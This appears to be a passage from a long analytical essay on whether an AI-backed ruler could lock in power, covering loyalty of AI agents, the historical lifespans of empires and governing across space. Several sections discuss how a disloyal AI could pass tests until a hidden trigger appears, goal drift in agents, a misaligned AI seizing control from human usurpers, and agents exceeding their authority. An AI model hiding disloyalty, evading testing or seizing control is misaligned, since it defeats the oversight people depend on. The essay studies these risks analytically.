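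A new ruler would also inherit machines that other people had built. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a programmer could alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into software a computer can run. The altered compiler would add a backdoor to Unix and copy the alteration into every new version of itself. Someone who read all the source code would find nothing wrong. A ruler who used each generation of AI to inspect and train the next would face the same danger, because a hidden loyalty in the first generation could pass to all the later ones.

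Filling posts with copies of the ruler, as MacAskill imagines Stalin doing, would not necessarily secure loyalty, since each copy might want to be in charge. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that humans care partly about themselves in particular, so copies of a human mind could come into conflict when each pursued its own happiness.

The AI could also benefit from a human coup. People who take power through AI have to trust it, and they will have alienated most of the humans who could have helped to restrain it. A misaligned AI might therefore find it easier to take control from a small group of usurpers than from a government with many independent institutions.

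### Keeping stored goals and working agents faithful

Preserving the record of a goal is the easiest part of keeping AI loyal. In the simplest form of error correction, a computer stores each piece of data several times and uses the version that most copies share. The chance that random damage will corrupt most of the copies falls exponentially as their number grows. Better error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

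Computers can also correct errors during a calculation. They split a long calculation into parts, run each part on several machines, and use the most common result as the input for the next part. Every extra machine reduces the error rate by roughly the same factor, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the calculation's length. If one more machine cut the error rate tenfold, a calculation a million times as long would need six more machines per part to be as reliable as before. This assumes that errors occur independently on different machines, which is reasonable for small hardware faults.

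But error correction ensures only that a program runs as written, and such a program can still change its behaviour as it learns. *AGI and Lock-in* compares this with how hunger, age, social pressure, and new facts or arguments change people's values. AI designers might eliminate most of these influences, but an AI with a job to do must keep learning facts. Its concepts may also shift. If people became able to copy their minds, an AI whose goal is to protect every citizen would have to decide what that goal meant, and its stored instructions might not settle the question.

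Frequent resets would prevent much of this change. For decisions too important to leave to a long-running AI, an institution could start several fresh copies and describe the situation to each differently. If their verdicts depended on the order of the arguments, something other than the founders' values must be influencing them. Fresh copies could also question an experienced one. If an accurate summary of its reasoning convinced them that it had broken a rule they never wanted broken, they could have it reset.

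Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution with complicated goals should have a central group of AIs interpret them. The other agents would only have to want to do what the interpreters intended, and could ask them when unsure. Checking for this would be easier than checking that millions of agents share the same subtle values. But corrupt interpreters would mislead everyone, so the institution would need several and would have to settle their disagreements before the other agents acted.

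Testing also has limits. Testers at least as capable as the AI they examine should be able to spot anything that would reveal a simulated crisis as a test, but they cannot produce every input. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number, which the testers could recognise but not calculate. It could also wait for a long series of events that would take too many resources to simulate. The institution would have to watch its agents closely whenever something unprecedented happened, or learn to read their thoughts well enough to find such a plan in advance.

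An argument that has corrupted one AI may also convince the testers who study that argument. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes dividing the work so that some testers watch for signs of a change in goals without seeing what caused it. They could then raise the alarm and reset both the AI and its testers.

### What voting can and cannot correct

An institution could also put important decisions to a vote among copies. If *n* copies vote, where *n* is odd, and each has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is:

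P(wrong) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of copies that err, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%.

The result changes greatly if the copies share some errors. The middle column below shows the result if every copy makes the same mistake in 1% of cases and their other mistakes are independent. Each copy is still wrong 10% of the time overall.

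| Copies voting | All errors independent | One in ten errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 101 | effectively none | 1.0% | 10% |

Majority voting among copies would be very effective if their errors were independent. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a ruler would need to keep its yearly risk of losing power to about 0.7 in a million. If it faced one critical decision a year and no other risks, 23 copies that were each wrong 10% of the time would be enough to keep the risk below that level. But if all the copies made the same mistake even once in 10,000 decisions, the yearly risk would be at least 1 in 10,000, over 100 times too high, however many copies voted.

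Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend having AI copies with slightly different backgrounds vote to counter drift that is "effectively random". Voting should help if one copy has gone astray because of something only it experienced, but it would do little about a flaw in the training they all shared. Disloyalty might also be harder to outvote than honest error, because copies with the same hidden aim could recognise the same opportunity and all vote to take it.

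AIs of several different designs would probably have fewer errors in common, but a ruler would find it hard to make them agree about its goals without also making the same mistakes.

### Drift and likeness in today's models

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents keep to a goal in a simulated stock-trading job when exposed to competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the agent's own record as that record got longer, which is a good reason to reset agents often.

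*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon et al., 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. Most of them resisted direct pressure, but they often drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted and could see its earlier actions. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

This second result shows a weakness in resets. A fresh copy starts with no history, so it needs an account of earlier events to do its job. If an agent that has drifted writes that account, the copy may drift in the same way. An institution could have separate agents write the account, but this would take more work and lose some detail.

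Both experiments involved short tasks, and the goals were set out in written instructions. Even 100,000 tokens is only about the length of a novel. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether an AI's deeper values would survive centuries of experience.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them.

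These were different models. Copies of one model would probably be even more alike, because they have the same parameters and differ only in what they have seen and in the random choices they make when producing text. The result concerns wrong exam answers rather than disloyalty, but it makes it unsafe to treat copies, or even rival products, as independent voters.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents exceeded their authority. A company can respond by stopping its agents and retraining them, but a ruler who depended on machines for protection might not be able to switch them off safely.

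### Humans ruling through AI, and AI ruling for itself

A human ruler who depends on AI needs someone to have solved alignment, and needs the machines to be loyal to him in particular. He must also decide whether they should obey his current wishes or his original ones. If an ageless ruler's machines follow his current wishes, the regime's aims will change whenever his do. Other people, or the machines themselves, might deceive or threaten him into changing his aims. If the machines follow his original wishes, they must sometimes disobey him, so he is no longer fully in charge.

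A group that cares more about its values than about its own power might accept the second arrangement. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that an AI with roughly the founders' values could be better for them than a long line of human heirs, because it would never have to hand over power to a successor. As a crude illustration, if each human generation kept 95% of the previous generation's values, about 70% of the original values would remain after seven generations. An AI that started with only 70% and never changed would match the human heirs by then and do better afterward.

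An AI that ruled for itself could make exact copies of itself, and it would not have to convey human values to a different kind of mind. If its goal concerned the state of the world, the copies would have no reason to compete. If each copy valued its own survival or rewards, they could turn on one another as human allies do.

Exact copies of the AI would still learn different things, so it would need to use resets, supervision and votes on them, as a human ruler would on machines. It would face a harder problem if it wanted a successor more capable than itself. Its goals might be scattered among many habits and rules of thumb, as human values seem to be, and it might not be able to write them down. The same habits in a more powerful mind could lead to very different behaviour.

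An AI could avoid the risk of a disloyal successor by never building a better version of itself, provided it could stop everyone else from building a better AI. If it had no rivals, it could also spend centuries testing a successor before giving it any power. An AI with competitors might have to either hand power to a successor it did not fully trust or fall behind.

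## How long empires and states have lasted

MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity requires a ruler to become safer with time, whereas Hanson's theory of rot implies that rulers get weaker. Records of when empires and states began and ended offer a rough test, because they can be used to estimate how the hazard rate, the chance that a surviving state ends in a given year, changes with age. If the rate falls, states become more secure as they get older. If it rises, they become more likely to end, much as people become more likely to die. If it stays level, a state that has lasted 500 years is as likely to end next year as one that has lasted 50.

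### Measuring the life of an empire

Much of this research uses figures collected by the political scientist Rein Taagepera, who measured the areas of empires in historical atlases. His *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978) tabulated about 30 empires and states from 3000 to 600 BC and gave durations for 20 of them. A second article continued to AD 600.

It is rarely obvious when an empire ended, so one way to measure how long it lasted is to count only the years it spent above half its greatest size. This leaves out the last years of Byzantium, for example, which held little more than Constantinople and part of Greece when the Ottomans took the city in 1453. By this measure, large empires have typically lasted about 180 years. The biggest empires of each era have become much larger over five millennia, but they have not lasted longer.

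Taagepera's *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* estimates that the effective number of separate political units, weighted by area, fell from nearly a million to 24 over 5,000 years. If the trend continued, the world would have a single state around the year 4000. Bostrom bases part of his singleton hypothesis on a similar trend. But empires grew without lasting longer, so a world state could form around 4000 and still fall within a few centuries. Writing, roads and guns gave rulers more control, but they may not have made empires last longer, because rivals and rebels had them too.

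The measurements are also old. *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera’s Lists of Largest Empires* (2020) warns that the English-language sources available in the 1970s were very Eurocentric. Peter Turchin, who later used Taagepera's lists, based a paragraph of a 2009 article on the belief that the Median empire reached the Indus in 600 BC, a claim the critic had not seen in five years of reading about ancient Persia.

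### Studies that find no ageing

*The Life-Spans of Empires* (Arbesman 2011) used Taagepera's data on about 40 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600. Their lifespans averaged about 220 years and fitted an exponential distribution, which means that an empire's risk of ending did not change with its age. Two later studies used larger samples and reached similar results.

| Study | Sample | Average life | Yearly risk of ending | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
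|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires | 220 years | 0.45% | 1.1% |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires | 298 years | 0.34% | 3.5% |
| Harper | 87 civilisations | 286 years | 0.35% | 3.0% |

In *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, Ciliberti (2025) checked whether the lifespans of empires fit an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation equals the average and the median is about 69% of it. The lifespans in his data had a standard deviation of 310 years and a median of 210, both close to the predicted values. A statistical test found no significant departure from the curve, but the test was lenient because he had taken the average from the same data.

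In *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, Harper counted how many civilisations had lasted beyond each age and found that the number fell at a constant rate. He gives a half-life of 82 years, but his rate implies 198 years.

These results also count against a view that *Theories and Models* attributes to the writer Nassim Taleb, that the longer a human project has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Escape velocity would produce this pattern, but none of the three samples shows it.

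Ciliberti suggests that older empires are no safer than younger ones because their neighbours keep adapting too, which biologists call the Red Queen effect. If this explains most of the risk of collapse, a ruler without rivals would avoid most of that risk.

### A study that finds ageing

*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found instead that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. Hanson cites this result in support of his theory. The study used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study the risk of death. For each age, the method compares the number of states that ended at that age with the number that had lasted that long.

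Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the study, describes its data in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025). The team analysed 324 states from between 2000 BC and AD 1800, and separately 291 from Seshat, a databank maintained by archaeologists and historians. In both sets, states became more vulnerable as they aged, and this pattern remained when the team left out dynasties, which often end in disputes over succession. The team also tried early and late estimates of when each state began and ended.

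People's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so almost nobody lives far beyond 100. But a state's risk of ending levels off, so a few states can last much longer than average. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) quotes the study's conclusion that new states have "some benefit of youth" that later fades.

A risk of collapse that rises with a state's age is harder to tell apart from a constant risk than it sounds. If a state's yearly risk rises evenly from 0.1% at its founding to 0.6% after 200 years and then stays there, the state lasts about 240 years on average. The table compares this with a constant risk that gives the same average.

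| Chance of lasting | Constant risk | Risk that rises, then levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 66% | 80% |
| 200 years | 43% | 50% |
| 500 years | 12% | 8% |
| 1,000 years | 1.5% | 0.4% |

Among 41 empires, about 27 would last 100 years under the first pattern and 33 under the second. A few wrong dates could hide that difference, so Arbesman might easily have missed ageing of this kind. Among Ciliberti's 168, the numbers would be 111 and 134, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

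### Why the results differ

The studies define the end of a state differently. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) describes how he built the list of states used in the ageing study. He dates the end of a state to a significant change in its form, function or sovereignty. This includes total collapse, but also Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that put a new dynasty on the Chinese throne. Kemp's colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describe a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years.

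The lists also contain different states. Kemp left out 30 polities because he wasn't sure they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. The 30 include Elam, in what is now Iran, and the Venetian Empire. Ciliberti counts Elam and the Republic of Venice among his five longest-lived cases. Leaving out long-lived states makes old states look more likely to end than they were.

Another of Kemp's rules could make young states look less likely to collapse than they were. He counted a state only if its institutions could work without the charisma of its ruler. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might therefore be left out of the data. Short-lived states also leave fewer records, so historians may not know about many of them.

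Start dates may also hide early failures. Ciliberti found that the average empire was already about two-thirds of its maximum size on its official start date. Historians had dated its beginning to after the riskiest part of its growth, when other would-be empires had already failed. The "benefit of youth" may therefore partly reflect which states historians record and when they say those states began.

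Mixing strong and weak states in one sample can hide ageing. Suppose half of all states have a 1% risk of ending each year, the other half have a 0.2% risk, and neither risk changes. The average risk starts at 0.6%. After 200 years only 13% of the weak states remain, compared with 67% of the strong ones, so the average risk among the survivors has fallen to 0.33%. If a real sample contains such a mixture but its average risk stays level, individual states must be getting more fragile as they age.

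The data therefore don't settle whether states age, but no large sample shows that they become much safer with time.

### Population, elites and money

In *Secular Cycles*, Turchin and Sergey Nefedov explain why farming states might break down every two or three centuries. During a long peace, the population grows faster than the food supply. Labour becomes cheap and land expensive, so landowners prosper while most people get poorer. The elite grows until there are too few estates and government posts for its ambitious members. They compete with each other, take more from the peasants and resist taxation, while the government has more soldiers and officials to pay. Eventually the government runs out of money and rival factions recruit the discontented, which leads to civil war. War, famine and disease then reduce the population and the elite, and growth can begin again.

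Turchin and Nefedov apply this theory to two cycles each in England, France, Rome and Russia. Eight cycles are a small basis for a general law, and when each phase began is partly a matter of judgment. The historian Robert Brenner had already objected in 1976 to explaining such changes mainly by population. After the Black Death, peasants in much of western Europe gained freedom while lords in eastern Europe imposed serfdom, although both regions had lost people. Brenner argued that the balance of power between lords and peasants decided the outcome.

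*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer simulation of the mechanism in the Old World. Small states that began with few people on large plains took about 500 years to reach a crisis. Their successors took only about 200, because they started with larger populations. About 30% of the simulated states collapsed from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. But all the largest empires collapsed from within, since few rivals were strong enough to invade them.

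If real states behaved this way, removing a ruler's rivals would change how its rule ended but wouldn't make it permanent. But the simulation assumed internal collapse, so its result isn't independent evidence that real states collapse from within. Ciliberti used a different model and concluded that a large empire is more likely to fall because of a massive invasion, a climate crisis or a natural catastrophe. He inferred this from changes in the sizes of empires, without examining why each one fell.

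Much of Turchin and Nefedov's mechanism might not apply to a state run by AI. Machines don't depend on the harvest, and a ruler who doesn't need nobles or officials has less to fear from people competing for those positions. But the government could still run short of resources, and AI systems with different goals might compete for computing power as nobles competed for land.

### Inequality and slow recovery

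Kemp puts more weight on inequality. According to *The People's History of Collapse*, he argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that inequality makes societies fragile. In his BBC article, he cites a calculation that the late western Roman Empire had reached three-quarters of the maximum possible inequality, at which one person would own everything the others didn't need to survive. He adds that many communities survived the collapse of their state and even prospered.

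Kemp also describes evidence of ageing that doesn't depend on the official dates of states. A system that is losing resilience takes longer to recover from each shock, and archaeologists can look for this in the remains of houses and farms. The Pueblo societies of what is now the south-western United States went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, or about every two centuries. These societies and the first farmers of Europe both recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before a collapse.

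This is better evidence of internal weakening than a list of dates, but it covers only two groups of societies and doesn't identify the cause. Scheffer and colleagues list environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and exploitative institutions as possibilities. A ruler with loyal machines might survive popular anger about inequality, but could still damage the environment or build a system too complex to repair.

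### Rulers, dynasties and institutions

How long power lasts depends on whether one measures a ruler, a dynasty or a system of government, as China's history shows. Haywood's *Here today, gone tomorrow* reports that emperors' reigns from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate, half of them within ten years. Dynasties lasted longer, though Washington State University quotes a finding that their upper limit was about 300 years. The imperial system lasted more than 2,100 years, with interruptions. After the Han dynasty fell in 220, for example, China was divided for most of the time until the Sui reunited it in 589.

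New rulers, including those who had destroyed the previous dynasty, restored China's imperial system because they found it useful. This would satisfy a founder who cared only that China had an emperor, but not one who wanted a particular family, policy or set of values to last.

The Catholic Church has outlived the Western Roman Empire, Charlemagne's empire and the Holy Roman Empire. It elects its leaders, so it doesn't depend on a ruling family producing a capable heir. It also survived losing much of northern Europe in the Reformation and the Papal States in the nineteenth century, whereas a singleton that lost so much would no longer be a singleton.

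The Church has also changed, for instance by allowing Mass in local languages in the 1960s. Tim Lenton, a co-author of the ageing study, told the University of Exeter that some past societies lasted much longer after a crisis but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". Founders who want their values preserved exactly can't rely on this kind of survival.

### States with few outside rivals

Tokugawa Japan probably comes closest to an experiment in ruling without competitors. The Tokugawa family took the title of shogun, or military ruler, in 1603. In the 1630s the government banned Japanese people from travelling abroad and began to restrict European trade, which it soon limited to the Dutch at Nagasaki. After the government crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japan had more than two centuries without a major war.

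About 260 lords still governed their own domains. To control them, the shogun made them spend alternate periods in his capital, Edo, and leave their families there as hostages. By the early nineteenth century many lords and the shogunate itself had money troubles. Famine struck in the 1830s, and reforms in the early 1840s largely failed. In 1853 the United States sent warships to press Japan to open its ports. Two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, led the revolt that overthrew the shogunate in 1868.

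Both sides can use this history. The shogunate's debts and outdated weapons fit Hanson's theory, but the government fell only after foreigners intervened. It also had rivals before then, since the domains had kept their own soldiers.

The shogunate's 265 years are not exceptional, since about 41% of empires would last that long at Ciliberti's average rate of collapse. If its fall counts as one failure in 265 years, the 95% confidence interval for such a regime's yearly risk runs from about 0.01% to 2%. If the fall is excluded on the grounds that foreigners caused it, the case rules out only a yearly risk above about 1.1%. That limit is more than three times the risk for ordinary empires, so the case can't show whether isolation made the regime safer.

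Deserts and the sea helped protect Old Kingdom Egypt, which lasted about 500 years and broke up around 2200 BC without a foreign conquest. Provincial governors had become more powerful, and drought may have contributed. This suggests a state can collapse without strong neighbours. But Egypt's governors, like Japan's lords, were people with their own ambitions and local supporters.

More cases would help, but isolated societies often left poor records. Kemp excluded 30 cases, including Rapa Nui (Easter Island) and the Tongan kingdom of the Tuʻi Tonga. Even with perfect records, showing with 95% confidence that such regimes had an even chance of lasting a million years would require about 4.3 million years of rule without a failure.

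### Whether past states are a fair comparison

The main objection to using this evidence is that every past state relied on people who aged, died and had their own aims, and nearly all had neighbours who could attack them. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that values might stabilise without special effort if four conditions held: technology had stopped changing, people no longer died of old age, AI was easy to align with any goal, and no goal gave its holders a competitive advantage. No state in the data met any of these conditions.

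The same study defines a stable institution as one that a very well-informed observer, who had watched millions of civilisations like ours, would expect to last. Historians have a few hundred states to study, none of which had AGI. An average life of 300 years is therefore a poor forecast of how long an AI-run government would last.

Nobody knows exactly what put past states at risk of ending. The lists record when states ended but not yet why, though Kemp hopes to add the causes later. Foreign invasion and disputed successions explain some cases, and AI might remove both. But if part of the risk came from growing complexity, or from something no one has identified, a government run by AI might face it too.

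How much this matters depends on how long the ruler wants to last. The next table uses Ciliberti's average risk, on the assumption that AI removes a given share of it and adds no new dangers.

| Share of the risk removed | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | effectively none | effectively none |
| 90% | 71% | 3.5% | effectively none |
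| 99% | 97% | 71% | effectively none |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% | 3.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.7% | 71% |

If AI removed nine-tenths of the risk of collapse that past empires faced, a ruler could reasonably expect to last 1,000 years. For the ruler to have an even chance of lasting a million years, AI would have to remove all but about one part in 5,000 of that risk. Succession, rebellion and invasion may well account for most of the risk, but the historical records are far too rough to show that they account for 99.98% of it.

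## Whether rule could survive the settlement of space

Every state in those records ruled part of a single planet. A country or an AI that reached space well ahead of everyone else might take so many resources that nobody on Earth could ever catch up. But settlements far enough away would be beyond its control, and one of them might grow into a rival.

### Seizing the Sun's energy

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. In his Forethought essay on economic growth, Davidson argues that a country able to collect the rest could raise its output about a billionfold, if it had enough raw materials. It might use a brief lead in technology, wealth or arms to take more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources, and then be strong enough to claim those beyond the solar system.

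Davidson doesn't know whether this race would be winner-takes-all. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw the danger and resisted. Its share of world output would then stay the same, but seizing resources could still make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country has 90% of world output because its technology is far ahead. Other countries would normally catch up once it had nothing left to invent. But if it had already taken 90% of the solar system's energy, they could match its technology and still have only a ninth as much energy.

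The share of sunlight the leader ends up with depends partly on how fast solar collectors can multiply. It takes about 31 doublings to go from collecting as much sunlight as reaches Earth to collecting all the sunlight there is. Suppose two countries start with equally large collectors, but one starts five years earlier. If the collectors double every year and neither country interferes with the other, the leader will have 97% of the sunlight once all of it is claimed. If doubling takes ten years, the leader will have only 59%.

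MacAskill also worries, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), that a country or company could turn a temporary technological advantage into "permanent material superiority" without any military action. But material superiority isn't the same as rule. A country left with a tenth of the Sun's energy would still have more than 200 million times the solar energy that reaches Earth, and the leader could conquer it only if attack were easier than defence.

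Current law may not prevent such a seizure. The Outer Space Treaty limits the territory that states can claim, but it also requires them to oversee their companies in space and lets owners keep what they launch. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) points out that states can extend their jurisdiction in this way. A leader might therefore own nearly all the machines that collect sunlight without claiming any territory.

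MacAskill suggests bans, a requirement for international approval, or an agreement that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The last would leave little time to act, because a space economy that doubled every year would grow from 1% to 100% of the size of Earth's in less than seven years. Haqq-Misra thinks new space treaties are unlikely to succeed. MacAskill says the relevant parties don't discuss such proposals seriously, presumably because they think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. If those parties are wrong, a leader might meet little resistance until it was too late.

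### Giving orders across space

No order can travel faster than light. The delay would matter more to AI systems that think faster than people, because more could happen before an order arrived. The last column below shows how long the wait would seem to a mind running at 100 times human speed.

| Destination | One-way delay from Earth | Delay as a fast mind would experience it |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 5 to 37 hours |
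| Neptune | about 4 hours | 17 days |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 420 years |
| Far side of the Milky Way | about 75,000 years | 7.5 million years |

A single ruler could probably govern the solar system, since European governments ran colonies when letters took months to arrive. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (2012), which discusses the novelist Olaf Stapledon's idea of a "commonwealth of worlds", says that federation could in principle extend from one planet to several. It treats unified government between stars as far more doubtful because of communication delays.

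*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that colonies cannot act as a single culture once messages between them take a large part of a lifetime to arrive, or much longer than cultures take to change. An "interstellar Napoleon" could not hope to control anything farther away than light travels in a lifetime, which is about 80 light-years for a human.

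An ageless ruler would not face the limit of a human lifetime, but its colonies could still change between messages. Colonies of fast-thinking machines might change so quickly that even the nearest star would be too far away to govern. A ruler that had stopped technological and cultural change could govern across a much greater distance, because an order might still make sense thousands of years after it was sent.

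A fleet would travel even more slowly than orders. If a colony at the nearest star rebelled, the ruler would learn of it 4.2 years later, and a fleet moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take another 42 years to arrive. The nearest star is a red dwarf, much dimmer than the Sun. If the colony's industry doubled every year, it could go from using as much energy as reaches Earth to using the star's entire output in about 22 years. The fleet might then face an opponent with the resources of a solar system. The ruler could station a loyal garrison there in advance, but it couldn't supervise the garrison from that distance either.

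*AGI and Lock-in* includes unauthorised space travel among the few things a dominant institution may have to prevent, because people who got away could build their own civilisation until it was strong enough to threaten the one they had left. Policing departures would be hard if a few small ships were enough to found a colony, because any launch that escaped might start a rival.

### Hanson's race for the frontier

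Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models the settlement of space with no authority controlling it. Colonists send out "seeds", ships that can start a new colony, toward "oases" such as stars. The first seed to reach an oasis owns it. Colonies have different values, or values that can change, and are free to act on them.

The average number of successful new colonies that each colony at the frontier founds is:

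G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the resources a colony has for building seeds, C is the resources each seed takes to build, and A is the number of seeds a colony must send for one to survive the journey. If a colony could build a million seeds and one in 1,000 survived, it would found 1,000 colonies.

But a colony that founds 1,000 others is growing more than it needs to. Another could launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and reach the next stars first. Its descendants would then hold the frontier until others gave up still more growth for speed. Hanson concludes that this continues until G falls to 1, when each frontier colony founds only one successor on average and none can go faster without dying out. Colonists who spend resources on anything that doesn't help them expand fall behind, so the values of whoever sent the first ships have no special influence at the frontier.

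Hanson says his result depends heavily on his assumptions, which are not the only reasonable ones. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he writes that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton that formed before anyone left the solar system could choose who went and what they wanted. If independent groups left first, no later ruler on Earth could call them back.

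### Colonies that never need to call home

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a ruler's values could survive at any distance. If every expedition carries the same stable goals, protected by error correction, each colony can pursue them without hearing from the others. Colonies might develop different methods, so they would carry identical rules for settling their differences if they met again. A civilisation that only wanted to outlive Earth could avoid most of the difficulty by occupying a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages between them would take only a few years to arrive.

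Shulman had made a similar argument in 2012 against the idea that the fastest colonists would crowd out everyone with other aims. Colonists who care about something besides expansion can still expand at nearly full speed, then turn to their real goal after claiming the available stars. Their ships would need to carry extra instructions, but these would add almost nothing to the mass of a ship that already needed an AI, engines and shielding. In his example, the extra load slows the ships by one part in a trillion, so after ten billion light-years they are a hundredth of a light-year behind.

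Over an infinite distance, even that handicap would be decisive. But the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so selection for speed can act for only a limited time.

This is a strong reply to Hanson's claim about selection, because it removes most of the advantage of caring only about speed. It is less convincing about loyalty, because error correction would not stop a colony's AI from drifting as it learned about a new environment. Each colony could carry its own testers and stored originals, but if those failed, no one else would be close enough to help.

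The number of colonies also matters. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If a ruler settled that many and each colony might independently abandon the ruler's goals, the probability of each doing so would have to be below about seven in a trillion for the ruler to have an even chance of keeping them all.

Losing one colony need not be a disaster. Loyal neighbours would surround a disloyal colony deep inside settled space, and might contain it if defence was easy. A disloyal colony at the frontier would be more dangerous, because it could found thousands of colonies around the empty stars ahead of it, and these would share its new aims.

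Even if every colony stayed loyal, nobody at the centre could change a policy or respond to an emergency. This arrangement could still count as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, in which a shared set of values can be the "agency" at the top, but it would not satisfy a ruler who wanted to keep making decisions.

### Deudney's case against settling space

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that people should not colonise space, because colonies would create severe new threats to humanity, and that space programmes should serve Earth instead. Bayesian Investor's review, also called *Dark Skies* (2023), says Deudney expects arms control and greater political unity to be the main safeguards against war, though he doesn't want a conventional world government. Colonies would make unity harder because they would have less contact with Earth, their cultures would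 drift apart, and many people who want to settle space hope to try out new political systems there.

Deudney fears tyranny as well as war. Bleddyn Bowen, reviewing the book, quotes Deudney's complaint that many visions of space "discount the potential for violence and totalitarianism". Both fears could come true, because a government that controlled a settlement's air supply would have great power over the people inside but little over other settlements. Space could therefore produce many lasting tyrannies without producing a singleton.

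Torres, whose work Deudney inspired, drew on evolutionary biology and theories of international relations to conclude in Nautilus that settling the universe could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls this "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed and warns that such scepticism could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

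A ruler who believed Deudney might forbid settlement and send out only simple machines to collect energy and raw materials. Everyone would then stay close enough for messages to arrive within a few hours, and this could work for hundreds of millions of years. Eventually the brightening Sun would force a move, and the ruler would have to trust somebody at a distance or move everything at once.

### How capable a ruler would have to be

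In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a "wise-singleton sustainability threshold", the level of ability a wise singleton would need to take over much of the accessible universe. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* explains that an agency is "wise" if it is patient and alert to existential risks, and a "singleton" if it is internally coordinated and has no opponents.

The threshold of ability that an agency without opponents would need to settle space appears to be low. Human intelligence would be enough, and so might great skill in only a few areas, because the agency could take as long as it liked to develop whatever it lacked. A delay of 10,000 years would be only a millionth of the ten billion years or so that it might take to settle the most distant reachable galaxies. The guide's lower estimate of what settlement would yield is 10^85 computational operations, enough to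 run 10^58 human lives in software.

By this standard, humanity already has the ability but isn't a wise singleton. The threshold is therefore a reason to think a dominant institution wouldn't need superintelligence to outlive Earth. It doesn't show that the institution would stay coordinated, because coordination is part of the definition. An institution that passed the threshold on Earth might stop being a singleton as its colonies spread, unless their goals stayed the same without supervision.

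### Aliens and threats no ruler could prevent

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson estimates that a ruler of Earth would meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years, which leaves plenty of time for rule that lasts a million years. Over longer periods, a lot depends on whether occupied territory is easy to defend. If it is, each civilisation could keep what it had. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it difficult to predict what would happen otherwise.

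The danger from aliens might eventually end. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space is expected to put all but a few dozen of the nearest galaxies out of reach. An institution that controlled its whole cluster by then would never face outside interference again. To get that far, it would probably need to be large and strong when it first met aliens, so it would have a reason to expand early. A ruler that stayed at home to keep control might therefore be safer from its own subjects but weaker against aliens.

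*Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a blog post, questions whether any agency could meet Bostrom's requirement that a singleton can prevent all threats to itself. It defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eventually destroy every possible agency, whatever that agency did. The candidates are:

- **Heat death.** The universe runs out of usable energy, so nothing can process information.
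- **A Big Rip.** Space expands so violently that it tears all matter apart.
- **A Big Crunch.** The universe collapses to a point.
- **Exhaustion of some other essential resource.** This could happen before the universe ends.
- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space falls into a lower-energy state, and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches.

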